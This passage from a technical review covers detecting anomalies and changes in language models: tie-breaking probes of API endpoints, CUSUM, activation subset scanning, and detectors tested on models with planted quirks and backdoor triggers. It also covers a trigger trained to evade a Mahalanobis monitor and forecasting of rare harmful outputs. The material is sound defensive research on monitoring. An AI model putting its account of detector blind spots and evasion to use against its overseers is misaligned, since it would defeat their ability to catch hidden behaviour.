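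Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect this from output text alone. They look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely token, rounding and other small variations make it give sometimes one answer and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, so that one answer disappears. The method has three steps:

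1. Send many short prompts three times each, and keep five that produce different first tokens.
2. Sample each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, sample each prompt three times and compare the frequencies with the record.

The method had an average AUROC of 0.90 on deliberately altered open models, and an AUROC of 0.87 on a model fine-tuned for a single step. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At the same cost, the next-best method that uses only output text had an AUROC of 0.61. But hourly checks add up to 8,760 tests a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about 88 false alarms.

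A live trial covered 53 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider), checked once a day for 23 days. A change counted if the average difference from the record stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this rule. In one case, the public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

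Persistence matters because a single check is weak evidence. If two tokens are exactly tied, three samples agree by chance one time in four, and all five prompts do so once in 1,024 checks. Across 53 endpoints, that is about once every 19 days. Requiring four days in a row practically eliminates these coincidences, but it delays detection by at least four days and misses any shorter fault. It would probably have missed the misrouting at Anthropic that peaked at 16% of one model's requests for an hour.

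### Why CUSUM can miss a short burst

CUSUM is also better at detecting lasting changes than short bursts, because it raises an alarm only when its running sum S reaches a fixed threshold. For a shift of one standard deviation and an average run length of a million, the threshold is about 12, and each shifted value adds 0.5 to S on average. A burst of ten values adds about 5, and then S drifts back to zero. CUSUM detects such a burst only about 5% of the time, but it would almost certainly detect the same shift if it lasted for 100 values.

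Tuning CUSUM to faint shifts makes it less sensitive to strong, brief ones. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the increment is 0.25x − 0.03, and the threshold is about 10 if we again set it for an average run length of a million. Three consecutive values of 6 add only 4.4, so S usually stays well below the threshold. S then takes about 140 normal observations to lose that 4.4, so CUSUM would respond only if several such bursts came close together. Even the simplest limit on individual values would have caught the burst, because a single value of 6 is a one-in-a-billion event in Gaussian data.

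A second CUSUM tuned to a shift of six standard deviations solves the problem for Gaussian data. Its increment is 6x − 18, so a single value of 6 adds 18 and triggers the alarm. Running both CUSUMs requires raising each threshold by at most ln 2, or about 0.7, which adds about 22 observations to the roughly 300 needed to detect the faint shift. But in heavy-tailed data, routine extremes would set off the second CUSUM constantly. A separate test with a threshold from a fitted tail is better for those values.

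## Searching many neurons at once for an anomalous group

The faint shift from the earlier examples, a quarter of a standard deviation in each of 400 units, is easy to detect once the units are known. Suppose they are hidden among a layer's 4,096 units and shift upwards on only 80 inputs. If each unit has a threshold that 5% of its normal values exceed, and the units are independent, about 205 units exceed their thresholds on a normal input, with a standard deviation of 14. About 217 do on an affected input, so an affected input doesn't look unusual on its own. But over all 80 inputs, the 400 affected units exceed their thresholds about 2,600 times instead of the expected 1,600, an excess of 26 standard deviations. Subset scanning searches for such a group when nobody knows which units or inputs belong to it.

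### Scoring a group of units

McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, developed the method for general tables of records and attributes, and researchers at IBM later applied it to activations. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on B normal inputs and store every unit's activation.
2. Run it on a test input and give each unit an empirical p-value, (1 + the number of reference activations at least as large) / (B + 1).
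3. Score a group of units by comparing the number of its p-values at or below some level u with the number expected by chance.
4. Search for the group and the level that give the highest score.

On a normal input, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a share u of them should be at or below u. If a group has N p-values and the actual share is f, the Berk–Jones score is

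N × [f log(f/u) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − u))]

when f is greater than u, and zero otherwise. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two shares. As in higher criticism, which some studies use as the score instead, trying many levels lets the search find either a few very small p-values or a larger number of moderately small ones.

### Sorting instead of trying every group

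A layer of 4,096 units has about 10^1,233 possible groups, but sorting the units by p-value avoids having to try them all. For a single input and a fixed level u, adding a unit raises the score if its p-value is at or below u and lowers it otherwise. The best group is therefore exactly the units at or below u, so f equals 1 and the score simplifies to N log(1/u). Only the p-values themselves need to be tried as values of u.

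For example, suppose eight units have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. There are 255 possible groups, but only eight of them are candidates.

| Units in the group | Largest p-value (u) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.8 |

The first four units form the highest-scoring group, with a score of 12.9. None of them would raise an alarm alone, because testing eight units separately with a total false-alarm rate of 5% requires a p-value below about 0.006. But if the units are independent, fewer than one normal input in 1,000 would have a group score this high.

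With several inputs, each unit has several p-values, and the search sorts units by the share of their p-values at or below u. The best group consists of the top units in this list, because swapping a member for an excluded unit with a higher share would raise the number of small p-values without changing the total number, and so raise the score. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) extends this result to elements with unequal numbers of p-values, provided the score rises with the number of small p-values, falls with the total number, and is convex.

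Sorting can also find the best inputs for a given set of units, but it can't find both sets at once. *Inhomogeneous Submatrix Detection* (2026) notes that searching every choice of rows and columns is infeasible in general. Subset scanning instead alternates between finding the best units for the current inputs and the best inputs for the current units until the score stops rising. The result may be only a local optimum, so users repeat the search from several random starts.

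### What ranks gain and lose

An empirical p-value depends only on the order of a unit's values. On anomaly-free data, it has the same distribution whether the unit is Gaussian or has infinite variance, so heavy tails do not cause false alarms. Massive activations do not cause them either, provided that the reference values come from the same position in the text. If a unit usually outputs exactly zero, those zeros tie and each gets a p-value of 1. One solution is to pick a rank at random from the tied range.

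But ranks discard the size of an extreme value. If the largest of 1,500 reference activations is 4, a test activation of 4.1 and one of 4,000 both get a p-value of 1/1,501. Neither would stand out, because two or three of 4,096 units will exceed all their reference values even on a normal input. A user would need about 41 million reference values per unit to raise alarms on single units with only one false alarm per 10,000 inputs. A generalised Pareto fit could give smaller p-values from less data, but it would require the assumptions about the tail that ranks avoid. As with capped sums, a separate test for single extreme values is simpler.

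The reference data also take up space, since storing 1,500 values for each of Llama-3-8B's 131,072 layer outputs takes 197 million numbers, 750 times as many as storing a median and a MAD for each.

### Tests on speech, false statements and personas

An early application, *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020), looked for recordings that an attacker had altered slightly to make a speech recogniser produce a chosen transcript. It scanned each recording separately with the Berk–Jones score, using 800 clean recordings as the reference. On the recogniser DeepSpeech, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.97 for one collection of recordings and 0.98 for another.

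At a different layer, the AUROCs were 0.16 and 0.04, so the altered recordings usually scored lower than the clean ones. The p-values in this study were small only for unusually high activations, so the attack probably lowered the activations in that layer. A user without examples of the attack would not have known which layer to trust.

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applied subset scanning to OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers of 4,096 units. The reference set was 1,500 true statements, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya." Each test set had 800 statements, 10% of them false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." The scan searched for the most anomalous combination of statements and units, using higher criticism as the main score.

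They scanned for both high and low activations in two ways. One version ran a separate scan for each and combined the flagged statements. The other used two-sided p-values and ran three times, removing the flagged statements after each round. For comparison, they trained a classifier on labelled true and false statements about other topics. The table gives averages over ten test sets. Precision is the share of flagged statements that were false, and recall is the share of false statements that the method flagged.

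| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Separate high and low scans | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| 20 | Two-sided scan, three rounds | 16.0% | 73.4% |
| 20 | Trained classifier | 33.0% | 74.2% |
| 24 | Separate high and low scans | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| 24 | Two-sided scan, three rounds | 14.9% | 68.5% |
| 24 | Trained classifier | 27.4% | 75.2% |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 10%, so the two-sided scan did only slightly better than chance. The separate scans had higher precision than the classifier but lower recall. The comparison favours the scans in one respect, because their reference statements were about cities and the classifier's training statements were not. Rateike and colleagues also used labels to choose the number of rounds based on performance.

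The best result, a precision of 69.3%, is fragile, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across test sets. Another ten runs in the paper's appendix, apparently at the same layer, had a precision of only 19% and a recall of 46%. In that series, precision rose to 93% when a fifth of the statements were false and to 100% when half were, while recall fell below 30%. The scan needs enough anomalous inputs in a batch to form a pattern. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) showed the same dependence with generated faces, where precision at one layer fell from 94% to 48% as the share of generated images fell from half to a tenth. An anomaly that affects one output in a million would almost never appear twice in the same batch.

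*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) used the method to find where a language model represents human traits and beliefs. The study scanned the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 14 personas, such as extraversion, utilitarianism and political conservatism. When the reference was statements that did not fit the persona, the scan found the statements that fit it with 77% to almost 100% precision and 76% to almost 100% recall.

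Precision was only 42% to 63% for nine of the 14 personas when the reference was statements from other personas in the same category, such as other political views. Random selection would have a precision of 50% if half of the test statements fitted the persona. A scan can thus work well when the anomaly differs broadly from the reference and fail when the difference is narrow.

### False alarms created by the search

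A search for the most anomalous group always finds one, even in normal data. In the opening example, the 400 affected units exceeded their 5% levels about 2,600 times in total. The 400 units with the most exceedances across 80 normal inputs would exceed theirs about 3,100 times, so the real group would look less anomalous than one that arose by chance.

The effect is just as large for one input. Among 4,096 independent units on a normal input, about 4,096u have p-values at or below u, so the best score at that level is about 4,096u log(1/u). This is highest when u is about 0.37, so a scan of a normal input typically selects about 1,507 units and gives a score of about 1,507, with a standard deviation of 31.

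If an anomaly gives 40 units p-values below 0.001, the layer has about 44 such p-values instead of the four expected by chance, an excess of 20 standard deviations. But the highest score is still near u = 0.37, and the anomaly raises it by only about 25. Restricting u to 0.01 or less solves this problem. The normal score is then about 189, with a standard deviation of 29, and the anomaly adds 182. But this restriction makes the scan less sensitive to faint changes in many units. Akinwande and colleagues allowed u up to 0.5. Rateike and colleagues used values from 0.05 to 0.5, so a p-value of 0.001 counted no more than one of 0.05.

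Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, found the same bias in scans of networks, such as neighbouring counties checked for disease outbreaks. On pure noise, the scan produced high scores and tended to select large values of u and oversized groups. Their correction replaces u in the score with the largest share of small p-values that a search over groups of the same size would find, on average, in normal data. They estimate this share from 200 sets of random p-values. In tests with planted anomalies, the corrected scan had an average F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for the best of six competing methods. Without the correction, it did worse than five of the six. Their search was limited to groups connected in the network, whereas a search over a layer's units can consider any group and so has even more ways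 to fit noise.

Random p-values are a good substitute for normal data only if the units are independent. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) points out that a rank-based scan needs only one set of simulations for each data size, whereas a permutation test repeats the scan many times for every new dataset. But reusing simulations this way also requires independence. With the correlation of 0.01 from the higher criticism example, the standard deviation of the normal score would rise from 31 to about 157, and a threshold based on simulations of independent units would cause constant false alarms.

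As with the search for directions of high kurtosis, the remedy is to run the entire scan on normal inputs from outside the reference set, which preserves the correlations between units. When the scan searches a batch of inputs, each batch counts as one case. By Gao's formula, certifying a false-alarm rate of 1% per batch takes 299 normal batches, or about 240,000 statements at 800 per batch.

### What the selected group means

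Subset scanning identifies the units responsible for an alarm, whereas distance-based detectors such as Min and colleagues' give only a score. But the selected group can be too large to be informative. At layer 24 of OPT-6.7B, with 10% false statements, the two-sided scan selected 15% of the units in its first round and 75% over three rounds. In the persona study, the groups for all five ethical theories shared 719 units, and only 15 to 57 units were unique to each theory.

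A group that reappears in repeated scans is not necessarily meaningful. When only 10% of the statements were false, Rateike and colleagues' scan detected them less accurately than when half or more were false, yet more units recurred in at least nine of ten test sets. This may be because every test set was compared with the same reference set. A unit whose reference activations happened to be low would look unusually active in every test set, with or without false statements.

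Correlated units are another obstacle, because many different groups can carry the same information. This happens even when researchers use labels to select units. *H-Neurons* (2025) trained classifiers to predict hallucinations and found that they usually needed less than 0.1% of a model's neurons. Classifiers using these neurons were often more than 10 percentage points more accurate than those using randomly chosen ones, so the selection was informative. But when Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with other features. Resampling the data also changed which neurons were selected. A scan's output is therefore better treated as a list of places to investigate than as the location of the fault. Repeating the scan with a fresh reference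 set would show which units depend on the sample, and comparing the group with an equal number of random units would show whether it carries any special information.

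## Tests of activation detectors on anomalies they were not told about

Researchers plant a known misbehaviour in a model so that they can check whether a detector finds it, but they build the detector from normal cases alone. They call the task mechanistic anomaly detection when the detector is meant to flag answers that the model reached in an unusual way, whether or not the answers look wrong.

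### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. In another task, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern one. Mallen and Belrose wrote 12 such tasks and fine-tuned eight models on each, giving 96 "quirky" models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

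The detector's reference data come from the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. The detector must then separate Bob's cases from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This is a reasonable test of an unknown signature, because the reference data contain no Bob cases and the detector has no description of the faulty rule. The answers also give little help in telling them apart, since Bob chooses between the same two words as Alice and is often right.

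In other ways the test is easier than the real problem. Each model has only one kind of anomaly, a name in the prompt triggers it, and Bob's cases are common in the test data. In the original version, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) prevented this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Their reference data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used twelve other names of each kind.

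### Three ways to score a case

The simplest detector is the Mahalanobis distance. For a list of activations x, and reference data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With one unit, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlations between them. If two units have a correlation of 0.9, a case two standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of 2.1, but a case two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9, because the units normally move together.

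Σ has no inverse when there are fewer reference cases than units. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, a 2026 paper that uses this distance as a baseline, makes Σ invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal. Min and colleagues ignore correlations and divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation. They score the change from one layer to the next, because planted behaviours showed most clearly in coordinates that barely vary on clean inputs. The signal appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2, so monitoring one fixed layer could miss it.

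The Mahalanobis distance treats the normal data as a single cloud. The local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares a case with its k nearest reference points:

reach(x, o) = the larger of the distance from x to o and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour

density(x) = 1 / (mean reach from x to its k nearest reference points)

LOF(x) = mean density of those k points / density(x)

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 is normal. A case 2 units from a cluster has an LOF of about 4 if the cluster's points are 0.5 apart, and about 1 if they are 2 apart.

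A batch method also uses the other cases awaiting judgement, without knowing which are anomalous. The most successful one in these experiments, quantum entropy, first rescales the data so that the reference has a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the principal directions of the test batch and computes

score = sum over directions of w × z², with w proportional to exp(cλ)

Here z is the case's distance from the reference mean along a direction, λ is the batch's variance in that direction, and c is a constant. If c is zero, the score weights all directions equally and ranks cases exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. If c is large, the score depends only on the direction with the most extra variance.

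To see why this helps, suppose a layer has 4,096 independent Gaussian directions and the anomaly shifts a case by 6.4 standard deviations along one of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal case averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of 91. The shift raises that average by only 41, so the AUROC is about 0.62. But if half of a large batch is anomalous, the variance along the shifted direction is about 11 instead of 1, and a score that concentrates on that direction separates normal from anomalous cases almost perfectly.

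### Results on quirky models

Mallen and Belrose trained a probe (a simple linear classifier) on each layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions, then used the list of probe outputs, rather than raw activations, as x in the Mahalanobis distance. The average AUROC over 11 tasks was 0.94. It was almost exactly 1 on the five arithmetic tasks but 0.78 on science questions, and it did not vary significantly between models. Probes trained without correct answers averaged 0.87.

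The result depended partly on the names. When EleutherAI, the research group behind these studies, repeated the test on Mistral 7B with varied names, the method did significantly worse. Among the alternatives that scored each case separately, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations did best, averaging 0.87. Quantum entropy, which does not score cases separately, averaged 0.94.

Johnston and colleagues compared a wider range of detectors on Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used ten tasks, six of which are in the table, and scored layers both separately and together. "Single" is the best AUROC of any detector that scores one case at a time, and "batch" is the AUROC of quantum entropy with all layers combined.

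| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral, single | Mistral, batch | Llama, single | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | First digit is one too high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City has over 30,000 people | Country is among the ten most populous | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| City is in the northern hemisphere | City is in the eastern hemisphere | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.58* | 0.62* |
| One sentence implies or contradicts another | Second sentence contains a negation | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.56* | 0.57* |
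| Review is positive or negative | Review contains a word from a positive list | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science question | Proposed answer appears in the passage | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57* | 0.39* |

An asterisk marks the tasks on which Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no anomaly to detect. Most of the near-chance AUROCs (0.52 to 0.57) on natural language inference, a task that uses sentence pairs, are Llama's, so they show little about the detectors. Mistral did learn Bob's rule, so LOF's AUROC of only 0.51 on its activations is a failure of the detector.

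Quantum entropy averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best single-case detector on each model. Two other batch methods, which fitted Gaussians to the reference and test data, averaged only 0.83 and 0.78 on Mistral, so access to a batch was not enough in itself. On sentence pairs, a single-case detector that used a different kind of feature, attribution, scored higher than quantum entropy.

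Attribution features estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. For an attention head, the estimate is

effect ≈ (average output − actual output)ᵀ × gradient

where the gradient is that of the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". This approximates how far the difference would move if the head produced its average output. With LOF, attribution scored 0.96 on Mistral's sentence pairs, but only 0.43 on its reviews, where activations scored 0.66. Averaged over tasks, the two were almost equal on Mistral (0.85 each), and attribution was slightly worse on Llama (0.73 against 0.76).

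Activations and attribution carry partly different information. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of LOF on activations, but only 0.60 with those of LOF on attribution. Combining the two kinds of feature did not reliably help. On sentence pairs, EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 with attribution alone and 0.47 when both feature sets were joined into one list. Averaging the scores of two separate detectors kept the result at 0.91.

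### Why detection failed on Llama

In a later update, EleutherAI described Llama 3.1 as "unambiguously quirky" even where detection was poor, and concluded that important anomalous behaviour could develop without these methods reliably detecting it. The evidence is narrower than this suggests, because Llama had learned Bob's rule on only two of the five non-arithmetic tasks, city populations and reviews. Reviews were about as hard for single-case detectors on Mistral as on Llama, so the clearest case is city populations, where the best AUROC fell from 0.99 on Mistral to 0.58 on Llama.

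The best predictor of success was the separation between Alice's and Bob's activations:

separation = (distance between the two group means)² / total variance

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the earlier example, a shift of 6.4 standard deviations in one of 4,096 directions of equal variance gives a separation of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.62. At a separation of 0.1, the AUROC is 0.999. Real directions have unequal variances, so the agreement is only rough, but the example shows how a distance that adds up every direction can miss a difference that the model represents quite distinctly and that someone with labelled examples could find easily.

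A different representation of the activations might make the anomaly stand out more. EleutherAI tried sparse autoencoders and normalising flows on two of Llama's later layers, 23 and 29. A normalising flow is an invertible network that transforms data to follow a simple known distribution, here independent Laplace variables. The averages over tasks were as follows.

| Representation | Score | Average AUROC |
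|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of active features never active in the reference data | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance without correlations | 0.73 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 |
| Normalising flow | Probability under the Laplace distribution | 0.58 |

The first four rows are nearly identical, and the scores were also close on individual tasks. The last row is probably lower because the flow learned from the original Llama. Fine-tuning or the format of the questions may have moved all the activations, including the normal ones, away from the Laplace distribution. EleutherAI stopped prioritizing the work after these results.

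### Comparing how losses respond to changed weights

A newer method uses a model's losses instead of its activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make about a thousand small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on each case. If two cases rely on the same internal computations, their losses should move together. The anomaly score is high when a case's losses correlate weakly, on average, with those of trusted cases. The reasoning is that a hidden behaviour must depend on weights that normal answers hardly use, because otherwise planting it would have damaged those answers.

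They tested language models with planted triggers that produced a hostile reply, using 313 clean and 313 triggered cases.

| Planted behaviour | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Marker word, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Marker word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Marker word, with training to evade the Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 1.00 |

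The third row is the most encouraging result for detecting unknown anomalies, because nothing on the surface of the text marks the trigger. The last row is weaker evidence, because the evasion training targeted only the Mahalanobis distance. The result does not show how the new method would perform against an attacker who targeted the correlations.

The method also reached an AUROC of 1.0 on quirky addition, but there the reference and test questions were equally difficult, and activation detectors had already scored 1.00 on the harder version. In a standard test with unfamiliar images, a plain nearest-neighbour distance did better than the method when the anomalies resembled the training images (90.6% against 86.5%). The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation methods. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it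 to check alarms raised by a faster monitor.

### SPARKER and small over-represented groups

All the single-case detectors above assume that an anomaly lies far from normal data. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) presents SPARKER, which instead looks for regions of the space where a batch contains more points than expected from the reference data, even if each point is ordinary. This also differs from subset scanning, which looks for an anomalous group of units.

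SPARKER uses a few Gaussian bumps, or kernels, usually five. Kernel i has a centre μᵢ and a width σ, and its value at x is kᵢ = exp(−|x − μᵢ|² / 2σ²). The model combines them as

f(x) = sum of aᵢkᵢ² / sum of kᵢ

where the weights aᵢ can be positive or negative. Training adjusts the centres and weights until f approximates the logarithm of the density in the batch divided by the density in the reference. Points from the batch attract a kernel with a positive weight, and reference points repel it. Dividing by the sum makes the kernels compete, so they tend to settle on different groups. The width starts large, to explore the whole space, and shrinks to isolate small groups. The test statistic is

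t = 2 × [sum of f over the batch − r × sum of (e^f − 1) over the reference]

where r is the batch size divided by the reference size. SPARKER computes t at several widths and combines the results into one p-value, after repeating the procedure on 300 normal batches to learn how large t becomes by chance.

In a test on text, Grosso and colleagues used lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* as the normal data and imitations written by Llama 3 70B as the anomalies. The imitations made up 2% to 20% of batches of 1,000 lines. A separate network converted each line into 384 numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, SPARKER had almost full power when 50 lines were imitations, at least five times the power of the other methods. The kernels also helped identify the cause. Many of the imitations began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), an opening that Dante never uses.

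One of the weaker methods, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average similarity k of pairs within and between the two sets:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from the batch, and y and y′ from the reference. If a share ε of the batch is anomalous, MMD² is ε² times its value for an entirely anomalous batch, or 1/400 of that value at ε = 5%. SPARKER loses less signal because it can concentrate on the region where the imitations cluster.

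SPARKER and distance detectors suit different anomalies. Grosso and colleagues compared SPARKER with four standard detectors in a one-dimensional simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 5% per point. When they placed the anomalies in the dense middle of the data, SPARKER caught 22% of them and the other four detectors caught none. When the anomalies lay in the tail, SPARKER caught 94% and the other four caught all of them.

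The text experiment used activations from a separate encoder, not from the model that wrote the lines, so it shows little about how SPARKER would perform on a monitored model's own activations. The allowed false-alarm rate is also high. Gao's formula implies that certifying a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 batches would take about 30,000 normal batches, and each would need its own training run.

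### Rare anomalies, tuning and harmless surprises

The quirky-model studies report AUROC rather than power at a strict threshold. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases were Gaussian with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch only 6% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Even that false-alarm rate is far too high for one-in-a-million anomalies. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' 313 clean cases are enough to certify a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but not one much lower.

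Rarity weakens batch methods more than other methods. In the example with a shift of 6.4 standard deviations, if half the cases are anomalous, the anomalous direction begins to stand out with a few dozen cases. If one case in 1,000 is anomalous, at least about 2.4 million cases are needed, according to a standard result on sample covariance matrices. EleutherAI also notes that a batch may not help if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, because each anomaly could then be the only one of its type.

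Results can also be biased because researchers often choose a detector's settings after seeing how it performs on the anomalies. On Llama's reviews, the Mahalanobis distance on attribution features had an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 31 but 0.32 with all layers combined, and a user without labelled anomalies would have had no reason to choose layer 31. The "single" columns in the table of quirky-model results have the same bias, since they give the best of many detectors. EleutherAI guarded against this by developing its methods on Mistral and reserving Llama 3.1 for validation, so the disappointing results on city populations are more informative than another high score on Mistral would have been.

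The largest gap in these tests may be that they don't measure false alarms on harmless but unusual inputs. The AUROC compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so it could be perfect even if a threshold set on easy questions raised an alarm on every hard one. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. EleutherAI found that in layer 16 of Mistral, Alice's hard questions about city populations were clearly separated from the reference data. An unfamiliar language or an unusual document format could plausibly move activations further than Bob's rule does. Measuring the false alarm rate would require setting the threshold on one collection of harmless inputs and counting the alarms on a different one.

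## Estimating how often a model produces rare outputs

Rare-event estimation predicts how often a model will produce a behaviour that someone has specified, such as giving instructions for making a poison. A detector instead searches for anything unusual in what the model has already produced. Estimation cannot find a behaviour that nobody has defined, but it can supply a rate that the earlier base-rate examples assumed, such as one anomalous output in a million.

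The obvious method is to sample many outputs and count the rare ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. Smaller tests can be very misleading. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

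An automatic judge classified those answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put 63% of the requests in this group. The judge was probably more accurate than that, since only 18% of the requests drew a harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B. But the base-rate problem applies to judges too, so their false-positive rate has to be well below the rate of the behaviour.

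### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer may test a thousand queries before release and receive billions afterwards. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the first number towards the second:

1. For each of m test queries, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
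2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair the i-th highest with i/m, the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, find the score at which the share is 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

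The straight line corresponds to ξ = 0 in the extreme value models used for alarm thresholds. It implies that −log p for the riskiest query falls as a power of n.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 and the tenth highest is 10^−8. Under a line fitted through these two points, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, as from 8 to 6, each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of 10^−4.5, or 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. If the highest test probability were 10^−6.5 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 20,000. Fitting ten points makes the forecast less sensitive to any one query, but Jones and colleagues still list dependence on the particular test set as a weakness.

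The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some limit. It can also be used to forecast the aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

As with repeated false alarms, many small probabilities can add up to a large one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions for the main comparison. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries and the aggregate risk for up to 500,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high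 or too low.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a limit | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probabilities were far too small to matter, some near 10^−40. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimates are the more dangerous error here.

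Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass, but the same instructions can be worded in many ways. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead counted sampled answers that contained a key word, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions that offered the model a power-seeking or self-preserving option, with an average error in the highest probability of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

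### Sampling from an altered model

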